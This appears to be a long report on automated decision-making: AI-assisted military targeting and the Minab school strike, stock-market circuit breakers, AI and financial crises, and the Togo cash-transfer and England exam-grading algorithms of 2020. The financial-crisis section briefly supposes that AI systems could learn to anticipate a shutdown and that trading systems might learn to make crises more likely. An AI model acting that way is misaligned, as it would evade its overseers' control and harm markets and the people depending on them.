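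During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was misidentifying the men in it.

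More studies of this kind will be difficult without better records of which strikes used AI. Airwars (2026) reported in March that a US military spokesperson had said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes used it. The military had accepted that it unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in 2024, during strikes that a senior official had said used AI targeting. If the military does not keep such records, it cannot know whether AI makes strikes safer.

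### The military case for speed

Planners wanted the first strikes to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Destroying a missile launcher on the ground prevents it from firing at a city or a ship, and a commander who waits for every check may lose more people than he protects. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Centcom, said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly while humans kept the final say over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir told The Intercept that its technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians when wars happen.

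The case for speed is strongest for targets that move or are about to shoot. It is much weaker for a building that had been in the database for years and would still have been there after another day of checking. If the UN mission is right about the commander, speed had some value, because he might have left. But that was true only if he was there in the first place, and the mission says the United States failed to verify that.

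The deadline also came from the planners' own government. Washington chose when to open the war and how many targets to hit on the first day, whereas the Patriot crews had no control over how soon a missile would arrive. There may have been good military reasons for Washington's timing, such as keeping the attack a surprise. Even so, Centcom could have spent the hours that Maven saved in preparing target lists on checking those lists, and the officials' accounts suggest that it used the time to meet a demand for more targets sooner.

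### Accountability and new checks

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. A preliminary internal review concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible, and the Pentagon then began a full investigation. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. On 14 July President Trump said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Officials who worked on the investigation said that by September it had been nearly complete for several months, but it was still unpublished in late October.

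The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had acted recklessly despite knowing of a substantial risk to civilians. Its findings aren't legally binding, though courts might use them later. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The proposed rules on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, because the UN's definition of such weapons applies to a single system that both selects and strikes a target.

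After the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force stopped letting the batteries decide whether to fire. In 2026, by contrast, the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a "program of record", which secures its long-term use across the military. The reduced civilian-protection office has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Defense officials told Turse that the office's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate the Minab strike.

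Palantir's new checks have already caught some anomalies, according to the person who described them. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a human. This check would have been well suited to Minab, and a computer can run it on 1,000 targets without fatigue affecting the results. Its value depends on using information from outside the target database, because rereading the entry that listed the school as a naval facility would reveal no inconsistency. It also depends on telling staff exactly which errors the software looks for, so that they keep checking for the others.

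## Automatic trading halts in market crashes

Maven helped Centcom act faster, whereas stock exchanges have for decades used a fixed rule to automatically pause trading for everyone.

A stock market coordinates thousands of strangers through prices. Buyers and sellers send orders to an exchange, whose computers match compatible orders and keep the rest waiting. If many orders are waiting near the current price, the market is liquid, and someone can sell a large holding without moving the price much. Market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell, supply much of this liquidity. In a crash, more people want to sell and fewer want to buy, so each sale lowers the price more than usual. A lower price should attract buyers, but it can also scare them off, because the sellers may know something they don't.

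A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move past a set limit. The halt gives people time to find out whether a fall reflects real news or a malfunction. Exchanges set the limit in advance because an official deciding during a crash would have only minutes to act and would hear from firms that stood to gain or lose from a halt. Like Perimeter, a circuit breaker is a form of pre-delegation, but it can only stop trading, and the halt ends automatically.

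American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and have struggled since to choose the limits. By 1998, a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, stopped trading for half an hour, though it was a drop of only about 4 percent. The exchanges proposed much wider limits because they feared that early halts might cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent. In 2013 the SEC introduced narrower limits based on the S&P 500, a broader index. The table compares the present thresholds, from the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, with those China used in 2016. All are changes from the previous day's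 close.

| | Index | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | S&P 500 (falls only) | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 (rises and falls) | 5%: 15 minutes | 7%: rest of the day | None |

In the United States, the first two triggers apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., as the SEC explains. If the S&P 500 closed at 5,000 yesterday, trading would pause today at 4,650 and again at 4,350, and would end for the day at 4,000.

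### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The market recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) spent months reconstructing the events for the agencies' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

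Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. Much of the trading was in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. By 2:30 p.m., unfilled orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, had taken more than five hours. Press reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

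High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. But these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster in response. High volume usually means that a market can absorb more sales, but part of this volume was the same contracts passing back and forth. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 percent rule, the program would respond to that volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times what these firms had absorbed.

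The E-Mini lost 1.7 percent in those seconds, and waiting orders to buy fell below 1 percent of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contract trades, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

In 2015 American prosecutors blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. His orders probably could not have caused it.

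### What the pause achieved

The CME's safeguard was meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the pause lets new orders arrive and match the waiting stop-loss orders. The regulators' staff found that selling pressure partly eased and more buyers appeared during the five-second pause.

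The important change after the pause was that buyers came back, plausibly because the short break gave them time to notice how cheap the contract had become. The fund's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising.

Still, a fall of 5 percent in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, might have reversed without any pause. CME Group, the exchange's owner, pointed out that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. This comparison is the nearest thing to a control group, but it comes from a company defending its own product, and the two markets differed in other ways. FIA also reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal while the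 number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short, at five seconds, after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause did not prevent a second crisis in individual stocks. Many market makers had programmed their own systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. At about 2:45 many of these systems stopped together. Staff then had to work out whether their data was wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Many others withdrew completely. In some stocks, the only bids left for sellers were placeholders that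 nobody had expected to use, so shares sold for a penny, while shares in other stocks sold for $100,000.

An exchange's halt stops buyers and sellers at once, whereas a firm's private halt removes one buyer while everyone else's sell orders keep arriving. Each firm's private halt was sensible for that firm, but together the halts caused the shortage of buyers that each firm was worried about.

That evening, people at the exchanges and at FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, undid the worst of the damage by cancelling over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. A small investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. Firms complained that nobody had known in advance which trades would stand, and the risk of cancellation had been one of their reasons for withdrawing from the market. The power to reverse decisions can therefore make a crisis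 worse if people cannot predict how officials will use it. The market-wide breakers had not triggered on 6 May. The SEC later approved clearer rules for cancelling trades and a trial rule that paused any covered stock for five minutes after it moved 10 percent within five minutes.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's stock market crashed in the summer of 2015, when the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent in three months. The China Securities Regulatory Commission responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the exact times at which the breaker stopped trading.

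On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, resumed, and ended for the day at 1:33, when the fall reached 7 percent. On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, so the market was open for about 13 minutes in all. That evening the commission suspended the rule. Shares in Shanghai had lost 12 percent since the end of December and those in Shenzhen 15 percent, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute.

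The usual explanation is the magnet effect, which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described in a 1994 model. An investor who needs to sell would normally spread the sales over the day to get a better price. If a halt looks likely, she may sell everything at once so that she isn't trapped. She sells now if

qL > c

where q is the chance of a halt, L is what it would cost her to be locked in, and c is the cost of selling in a hurry. Suppose c is 1 percent of the value of her shares. If a halt would close the market until tomorrow and cost her 5 percent, she sells once she thinks a halt is more than 20 percent likely. Other investors do the same, the price drops towards the limit, and q rises for everyone who is still waiting. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost her 1.5 percent, she waits until it is 67 percent likely.

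These invented figures show why China's limits were badly placed. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, the gap is 13 points, with another short pause in between.

Jian and colleagues compared second-by-second futures prices from the four days with earlier data from days without a breaker. As the index neared a limit, neither the chance of a price fall nor ordinary volatility changed. But sudden jumps became more likely, and demand to trade rose without a matching rise in the orders available to meet it. The researchers found no such link between jumps and the limits in the earlier data. Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the market in finding a price and added to volatility.

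All of this evidence comes from two bad days in the same week. A weak survey of Chinese manufacturers appeared on the Monday, and the central bank was letting the currency fall, so it is hard to accept Jian and colleagues' claim that no major economic news came out during the period. Deng Ge, a spokesman for the commission, said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). That seems about right, since shares fell a good deal further later in January, when the rule was no longer in force.

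The rule was easier to withdraw than most of the other systems in these cases. The commission could admit its mistake and withdraw the rule within a week because the rule's effects were public and the commission had kept the authority to suspend it.

### The American halts of March 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the American circuit breaker stopped trading four times, each time at the 7 percent trigger. The market did not reach the 13 percent trigger on any of those days. If there had been a strong magnet effect after trading resumed, as many people believe there was in China, the market should have been more likely to reach the second trigger.

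Studies disagree about whether a magnet effect appears in the minutes before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that in March 2020 traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the reverse of a magnet effect. As an association of exchanges, it has an interest in a favourable result. Dong, Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, which includes a simulated stock market. In most of the circuit-breaker events they examined, trading volume fell and the market became steadier near the limit. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Their mathematical model predicts that volatility rises sharply as the market nears the limit, and they report that market data supports this. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices in March 2020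 had seemed to fall faster on the way to the threshold, but it also cited the New York Stock Exchange's observation that on three of the four days the market then stayed near that level for most of the day.

The March halts are hard to study partly because the index spent little time approaching the limit. Investors had decided overnight to sell, so three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and on 16 March the index passed the limit almost as soon as trading began.

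There is more agreement about what happened after the halts. WFE found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in affected trading with changes in a comparison group. It finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher immediately after reopening, but that trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. It concludes that the halts helped overall. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, has asked whether such frequent pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". The halts probably made selling more orderly without changing how far prices had to fall, because prices were responding to real news about the pandemic.

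These halts also had a clear procedure for review. The SEC asked the exchanges to study them, and a group that included investment firms delivered the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). Under the permanent rules of 2022, exchanges must analyse any future halt and send the SEC their recommendations within six months.

### If AI makes crises faster

Circuit breakers halt trading on an exchange, but many financial crises happen elsewhere, when banks stop lending to one another or depositors all want their money back, and there is no single market to halt. Central banks usually respond with emergency loans, after officials have judged who needs them and on what terms.

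Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada think AI may leave too little time for this. In a policy brief, they argue that AI will speed up crises and help firms find ways around regulations (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025). Using a game-theoretic model, they attribute the danger to systems that process information better and faster than people, learn from the same data, and act on predictions of what other systems will do (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024).

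A small game with invented payoffs shows how the last of these can start a run. Two banks have each lent to a fund. If both keep lending, each earns 2. If one pulls out, it gets 1 and the other loses 10. If both pull out, each gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other bank pulls out. Staying is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p and leaving is worth 1 − p, so a bank leaves once p is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. AI can make the crisis worse without changing these payoffs. If both banks' systems can estimate p and act on it within seconds, the run may be over before a central banker has read the first message about it.

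Now suppose the central bank has promised to lend automatically, so that a bank left behind loses nothing. Staying is worth 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 − p unless the other bank is certain to leave. The promise prevents the run, and the central bank may never have to lend. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, make this argument for "triggered standing facilities", which start providing support under rules fixed beforehand. They also want authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and form partnerships with the private sector. A direct link could let an authority query a bank's system about how it would react to a shock, instead of waiting for staff to make phone calls.

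Danielsson (2025) doubts that an off switch would be an adequate substitute. In *AI and financial stability*, slides for an event at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Danielsson argues that firms depend on their AI systems to function, so shutting them down might cause more disruption than it prevents. The systems may also learn to anticipate a shutdown. The 2010 crash supports the first point, since much of the damage came from market makers' systems switching themselves off. The second resembles the magnet effect, in which traders anticipate a halt.

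In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress. It also said that trading systems might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

The argument about speed is still mostly theoretical. Nobody has yet documented a financial crisis caused by modern AI, and a model showing that one is possible doesn't establish that it is likely. Runs were also getting faster without AI. In March 2023 depositors used ordinary online banking to try to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. This strengthens the case for quicker support but weakens the case that AI is the reason for it. Better analysis by AI might even calm some crises. In 2010 market makers stopped trading partly because they could not check their data quickly enough, and a system able to check it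 faster might have kept buying.

Public AI systems might also share the weaknesses of private ones. Danielsson's (2026) lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, list as a risk that public and private institutions may all depend on the same few leading models. If a central bank's system and a commercial bank's system misread an event in the same way, they will agree, and a direct link between them will not expose the error, much as two Patriot batteries with similar software confirmed each other's false missile detection.

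The most serious objection to automatic support is that banks have a reason to take more risk if they know the central bank will cover their losses past a certain point. They may also try to push prices to the trigger to collect the support. Keeping the trigger secret would reduce this problem, but a secret promise cannot reassure anyone, as the Soviet Union's silence about Perimeter also showed.

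Support is also much harder to undo than a halt. Under the delegation rule, an exchange can accept frequent false alarms in return for speed, because a mistaken five-second pause does little harm. A central bank that lends $50 billion on a false signal cannot demand the money back the next morning without risking the run it was trying to prevent, and taxpayers may bear any loss. A cautious version would automatically release a small, short-term loan against good collateral at once and leave anything larger to officials, who would then have hours rather than minutes to decide.

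## Algorithms that allocated cash and exam grades in the 2020 pandemic

In April 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, wanted to send cash to people who had lost their incomes in the lockdown, but it had no register of who was poor. England had detailed records on its pupils but had cancelled the exams that decide their grades. Both governments used an algorithm to make up for the missing information. Togo used its algorithm to select who received payments in a programme that ran until the following summer. England withdrew the grades its algorithm produced after four days.

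Only Togo's algorithm used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. England's was a statistical formula, so its failure is weak evidence about the accuracy of current AI. It is better evidence of how people react when a government replaces a familiar procedure with a calculation.

### Togo's missing register

The Togolese programme was called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewé. The main source for its history is *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, who helped build the later version as well as evaluate it.

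The first version applied a fixed rule to the voter roll, which the government had updated in late 2019 and which listed each person's home area and occupation. People dialled in from any mobile phone and entered their details. Those registered in greater Lomé, the capital region, with an informal occupation such as hairdresser or taxi driver received about $20 a month by mobile money. The system logged 4.4 million registration attempts on the first day, and roughly 510,000 people received payments.

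This rule suited a lockdown that had put street vendors out of work, but it was not a good way to identify poor people in the countryside. Later in 2020 the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The last census dated from 2011 and had not asked about wealth. More recent surveys had reached only a small fraction of households, and the government had neither the time nor the money to build a register during the pandemic.

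### Satellite images for places, phone records for people

To find the poorest cantons, the researchers averaged published wealth estimates for the 2.4 km by 2.4 km squares of land in each canton, giving more weight to populated squares, and ranked the results. Other researchers had produced the estimates by training software on household surveys from neighbouring countries and applying it to satellite images of Togo. The estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with household consumption in a Togolese survey, which is good enough to separate very poor areas from richer ones but not to rank similar areas reliably.

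The researchers built a second model to choose people within those cantons. In September 2020 the national statistics institute interviewed mobile subscribers by phone and got 8,915 usable responses in two weeks. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each person's household consumed, matched the estimates to phone records, and trained the model to predict consumption from phone use alone.

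The records covered who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which mast, along with data use and mobile-money payments. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) adds that operators also record the mobile-money balances of sender and recipient. The software reduced these records to between 857 and 1,042 measures per subscriber. The most informative measures were about location, while others covered calls at night and the use of data and mobile money.

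Applicants still had to dial in and be on the voter roll in an eligible canton, but the phone score now determined which of them were paid. The budget covered 29 percent of registrants, so the programme paid those with the lowest predicted consumption. People had set the budget and the number of cantons, and the model effectively made the individual decisions.

### How many of the poorest it reached

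Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with other ways of choosing the same number of people. The table shows how many of every 100 people in the poorest 29 percent would have received money under each method. The first column covers the actual rural programme, and the second covers a simulated nationwide one.

| Method | Rural programme | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 47 | 50 |
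| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39 | 45 |
| Poorest cantons | 33 | 48 |
| Informal workers (the first Novissi rule) | 22 | 24 |
| Farm workers first | 41 | 52 |
| Random choice | 30 | 29 |
| Register of household assets | 30 | 54 |
| Register with a ten-question poverty score | No data | 60 |
| Register with a fuller household test | No data | 63 |

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic options the government had considered. In the rural programme, choosing the poorest cantons would have missed 67 of every 100 poor people, while the phone model missed 53, or 21 percent fewer. In the nationwide simulation, choosing the poorest cantons missed 52 and the phone model missed 50, or 4 percent fewer.

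The phone model wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more people than a full register would have, though Togo had no such register. For every 50 people the phone model missed, a register of assets would have missed 46 and a fuller household test 37. The researchers fitted the household test to the same survey they used to judge it, which gave it an advantage. A real register would have been older and less accurate.

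The comparison with geography leaves out the simpler option of paying farm workers first. The government could have done this without phone records, using the occupations already on the voter roll and a recent survey showing that farmers were the poorest group. Compared with this rule, the phone model's advantage in the rural programme falls to about 10 percent, and in the nationwide simulation the farm rule did slightly better. The government had not considered the rule, but it was feasible and would have been much easier to explain to a rejected applicant.

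The researchers also had no direct measure of who was poor in the rural programme, so they used an estimate based on 12 facts about each household. In an earlier survey, those facts had accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. One of them was the prefecture, so the comparison is biased towards any method that uses location, including the phone model. The methods are probably ranked in the right order, but the gaps between them are less certain than they appear in the table.

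Another option was to pay everybody less. The budget of about $4 million would have given each of the 154,238 registrants $26, compared with about $89 for each of the 29 percent. In simulations, every targeting method did more good than equal payments if the number of recipients was well chosen. The researchers assumed that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. This makes reaching the poorest extremely valuable, and a weaker assumption would make equal payments look better.

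### People without a score

Novissi paid by mobile money, so people without access to a phone could not receive it under any of these methods. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 65 percent of individuals owned a phone, including 71 percent of rural men but only 33 percent of rural women. More people had probably acquired phones by late 2020, and an applicant could use a relative's phone if she had her own SIM card. But a new SIM card had no history from which to calculate a score. About 27 percent of registrations did not match any recent phone activity.

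Many more people missed out because they never registered than because the model rejected them. About 40 percent of the voters in eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried eventually succeeded, after an average of four tries. If poor voters tried and succeeded at the same rates as others, about 40 of every 100 would have tried and 29 would have succeeded. The model selected about 61 percent of the poor people who registered, so 18 of those 29 would have been paid. In this rough calculation, 71 people missed payments because they did not register and another 11 because the model did not select them, so radio advertising and a simpler form might have helped more than better software.

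The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women systematically more often than men, and they found no significant exclusion of particular ethnic groups. But their test covered only heads of households with a working phone number, so it left out rural women who had no phone.

Aiken and colleagues obtained consent from the people they surveyed before matching their answers to phone records. The article does not describe obtaining consent from the rest of the 5.8 million subscribers whose records they held. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and restricted access to the data, but acknowledge that it is often still possible to identify some people in such records.

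The article also doesn't describe a way to appeal. A useful explanation would have been hard to give, whatever the law required, because each score was made from about 900 measures of how a person used their phone. A farmer who could show an official that her harvest had failed would still have struggled to dispute her score.

### Later evidence on Novissi

Later research has done more to test the phone model than to support using it unchanged elsewhere. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the model's accuracy differed between regions of Togo. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) examined how recipients shared phones. Sharing matters because each score is tied to a SIM card, and if three relatives make calls on the same card, the score describes none of them accurately.

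In a randomised trial of the rural payments run by several of the original researchers, recipients reported better food security and mental health than people who did not receive the money. The researchers could not detect these improvements in phone data. A model that can roughly rank people by long-term poverty may therefore be unable to identify who has become hungrier since last month, which a relief agency also needs to know.

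The model also goes out of date. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records from about 18 months earlier, the share of payments that reached the right people fell by 10 to 14 percent, which erased most of the advantage over targeting by geography. A government could prepare the contracts with phone companies and the questionnaire in advance, but it would need to run a new survey and retrain the model once a crisis began.

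### England's formula for missing exams

In England most pupils take GCSE exams at 16, and those who hope to go to university usually take A levels at 18. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to replace them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes what the regulator did and why.

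Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. It trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades. Teachers predicted an A or above for 37.7 percent of A-level entries, whereas only 25.2 percent had reached that level in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

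Optimism alone might have been tolerable, but some schools had been more generous than others. If Ofqual had accepted every prediction, a pupil at a strict school could have lost a university place to an equally good pupil at a lenient one. It therefore calculated how many of each grade a school should get, using the formula

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

P is the share of this year's pupils who should get a certain grade or higher in one subject, and C is the share of the school's past pupils who did. The other terms adjust for a stronger or weaker year group. Ofqual used national data to predict results from pupils' earlier exams. The predicted share is q for this year's pupils and p for past pupils. The share of pupils with earlier results on record is r. If that share differed between this year's and past pupils, Ofqual used the lower one.

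Suppose that 20 percent of a school's past pupils got an A or better in history. From their earlier exams, national data would have predicted 25 percent for them and 30 percent for this year's pupils, and 80 percent have records. Then

P = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × (20% + 30% − 25%) = 4% + 20% = 24%

The year group looks five points stronger, but the school gets credit for only four of them because a fifth of its pupils have no records. The calculation also carries forward the school's history of doing somewhat worse than predicted.

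### From a school's share to a pupil's grade

The algorithm then used the ranking to turn the school's share into individual grades. In a history class of 25, a share of 24 percent meant that the top six pupils got an A or better. If the teacher had predicted an A for nine pupils, the seventh, eighth and ninth dropped to a B. It made no difference how close the seventh pupil was to the sixth, because the ranking did not record the gaps between pupils. Ofqual then shifted some pupils near the grade boundaries to bring the national results into line.

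The formula could predict a school's overall results accurately and still give an individual pupil a badly wrong grade. If nobody at a school had achieved the top grade, A*, in the past three years, and the 2020 group had no stronger an academic record, the formula allowed no A* there. That would usually have been correct, but an exceptional pupil at such a school could not get the grade, whatever she had done in class. The formula also determined how many pupils failed. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of a school's 89 past pupils had failed, so the formula required one fail among the 35 current pupils and gave it to the pupil ranked last, regardless of the teacher's predicted grade.

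Small classes needed a different rule, because three or four past results are a poor basis for any prediction. Ofqual measured a class by an average that gives more weight to the smaller number:

h = 2 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pupils this year and n₂ the number in the past data. If h was below 5, the school got the grades its teachers had predicted. If h was above 15, only the formula counted. Between 5 and 15, the teachers' predictions had a weight of (15 − h)/10. A class of 6 with 18 past pupils has an h of 9, so the teachers' predictions counted for 60 percent. If the teachers had put half the class at A or above and the formula gave 24 percent, the final share at A or above was 39.6 percent.

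Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for this exception for very small classes, but the exception let only some pupils benefit from their teachers' optimism. In Latin, where 72 percent of schools had very small groups, the share of A* grades was 19 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics. Private schools tend to have smaller classes and teach more Latin, so the exception probably helped them most. Ofqual had considered lowering grades in large classes to keep the national total down, but rejected this as unfair to the pupils in them.

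### Results day

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' predictions in England, about 280,000 entries, according to *A level results* (McShane, 2020). The education magazine Tes reports in *A levels 2020* (2020) that the algorithm raised only 2.26 percent. Most changes were by one grade, but 3.5 percent of entries fell by two or more.

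About 59 percent of grades were the same as the teacher's prediction. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 percent were the same or within one grade, but that figure includes pupils who fell by a single grade. If a pupil's university had asked for an A, a B did not meet the offer.

The evidence that the calculated grades were accurate was also weaker than it looked, because Ofqual tested the method on the assumption that the rankings of pupils were correct. It used 2019 pupils, whose real results it knew. Excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries, more than 90 percent of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. In 2020, teachers had to produce the rankings, sometimes for hundreds of pupils they had never taught together.

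AACRAO's *Almost 40% of teacher A-level assessments downgraded*, published by an American association of university registrars, reports that disadvantaged pupils were the worst hit, but Ofqual found no evidence that its process had introduced bias. Both claims could be right. If teachers in poorer areas had predicted grades more optimistically, the algorithm would have lowered more of their predictions, which their pupils would have felt, while leaving the gap in final results between disadvantaged pupils and others about as wide as in earlier years.

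### The reversal and what replaced the formula

Scotland had withdrawn a similar scheme two days before the English results came out, which made England's harder to defend. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education. Whittaker's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports that head teachers were already warning of volatile results between schools and pupils. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and decided to award the teachers' grades, including for the GCSEs due that week. In the end, each pupil kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

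The grades were easy to change because the teachers' predictions were already on file. University places were harder to restore because some universities had turned pupils down during those four days and given their places to others.

Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, stepped down on 25 August, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had called the results a "robust set of grades" on the day they came out, and later that month he told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But the formula had done roughly what ministers asked of it. In March Williamson had told Parliament that grades should follow a similar pattern to those of other years, and no method could have achieved that while also accepting teachers' predictions, which were far above the usual results.

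The reversal inflated grades. Because no student could receive a grade below the teacher's prediction, at least 37.7 percent of A-level entries in England received an A or better, compared with 25.2 percent a year earlier and 27.6 percent under the algorithm. Exams did not take place in 2021 either, and teachers' grades raised the share to about 44 percent. It returned to roughly its 2019 level only in 2023, after two years of deliberately tighter grading.

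Pupils in those years gained an advantage over people who took exams before or after them, at least with employers who compared grades without checking the year. The new rule also kept the errors that Ofqual had tried to remove, because a pupil at a generous school still got higher grades than an equally able pupil at a strict one. The rule may have been fairer to exceptional pupils at weak schools, but nobody can count them because nobody knows what they would have scored in the exams.

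### Why Togo's scheme survived

Novissi missed more than half the people it was meant to find, even among those with phones, so making fewer mistakes does not explain why it survived. It was "accepted" only in the sense that no protest forced the government to withdraw it. Poor villagers who never heard about the programme, or gave up after four attempts to register, cannot be counted as supporters.

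People judged the two schemes differently partly because they compared them with different things. Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with paying whole districts, and the model did better. If a good register had existed in Togo, the same model with the same errors would have looked worse than the alternative. Ofqual compared its grades with those of 2019, and they looked generous because the share at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher. Pupils compared them with the grades their teachers had expected, and the share of top grades was 10 percentage points lower.

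The fairest comparison is with the best procedure available at the time. In Togo, the alternatives were targeting by geography or the farm-worker rule, and the phone model had a modest advantage over them in the rural programme. In England, the alternative was the teachers' grades, and whether the algorithm was better depends on whether it matters more to treat schools alike or to avoid failing a pupil because of her school's past results. Ofqual had good reasons to put treating schools alike first, but it seems to have overestimated how many people would accept that choice once they had seen individual cases.

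Togo was also giving out new money, so a rejected applicant was no worse off than before, though she may well have been hungry. The people who missed out were scattered across 100 poor cantons. In England, about 280,000 exam entries were graded below the teacher's prediction, and the students all found out on the same morning. They were in touch with one another, had teachers and parents to speak for them, and stood to lose a university place within days.

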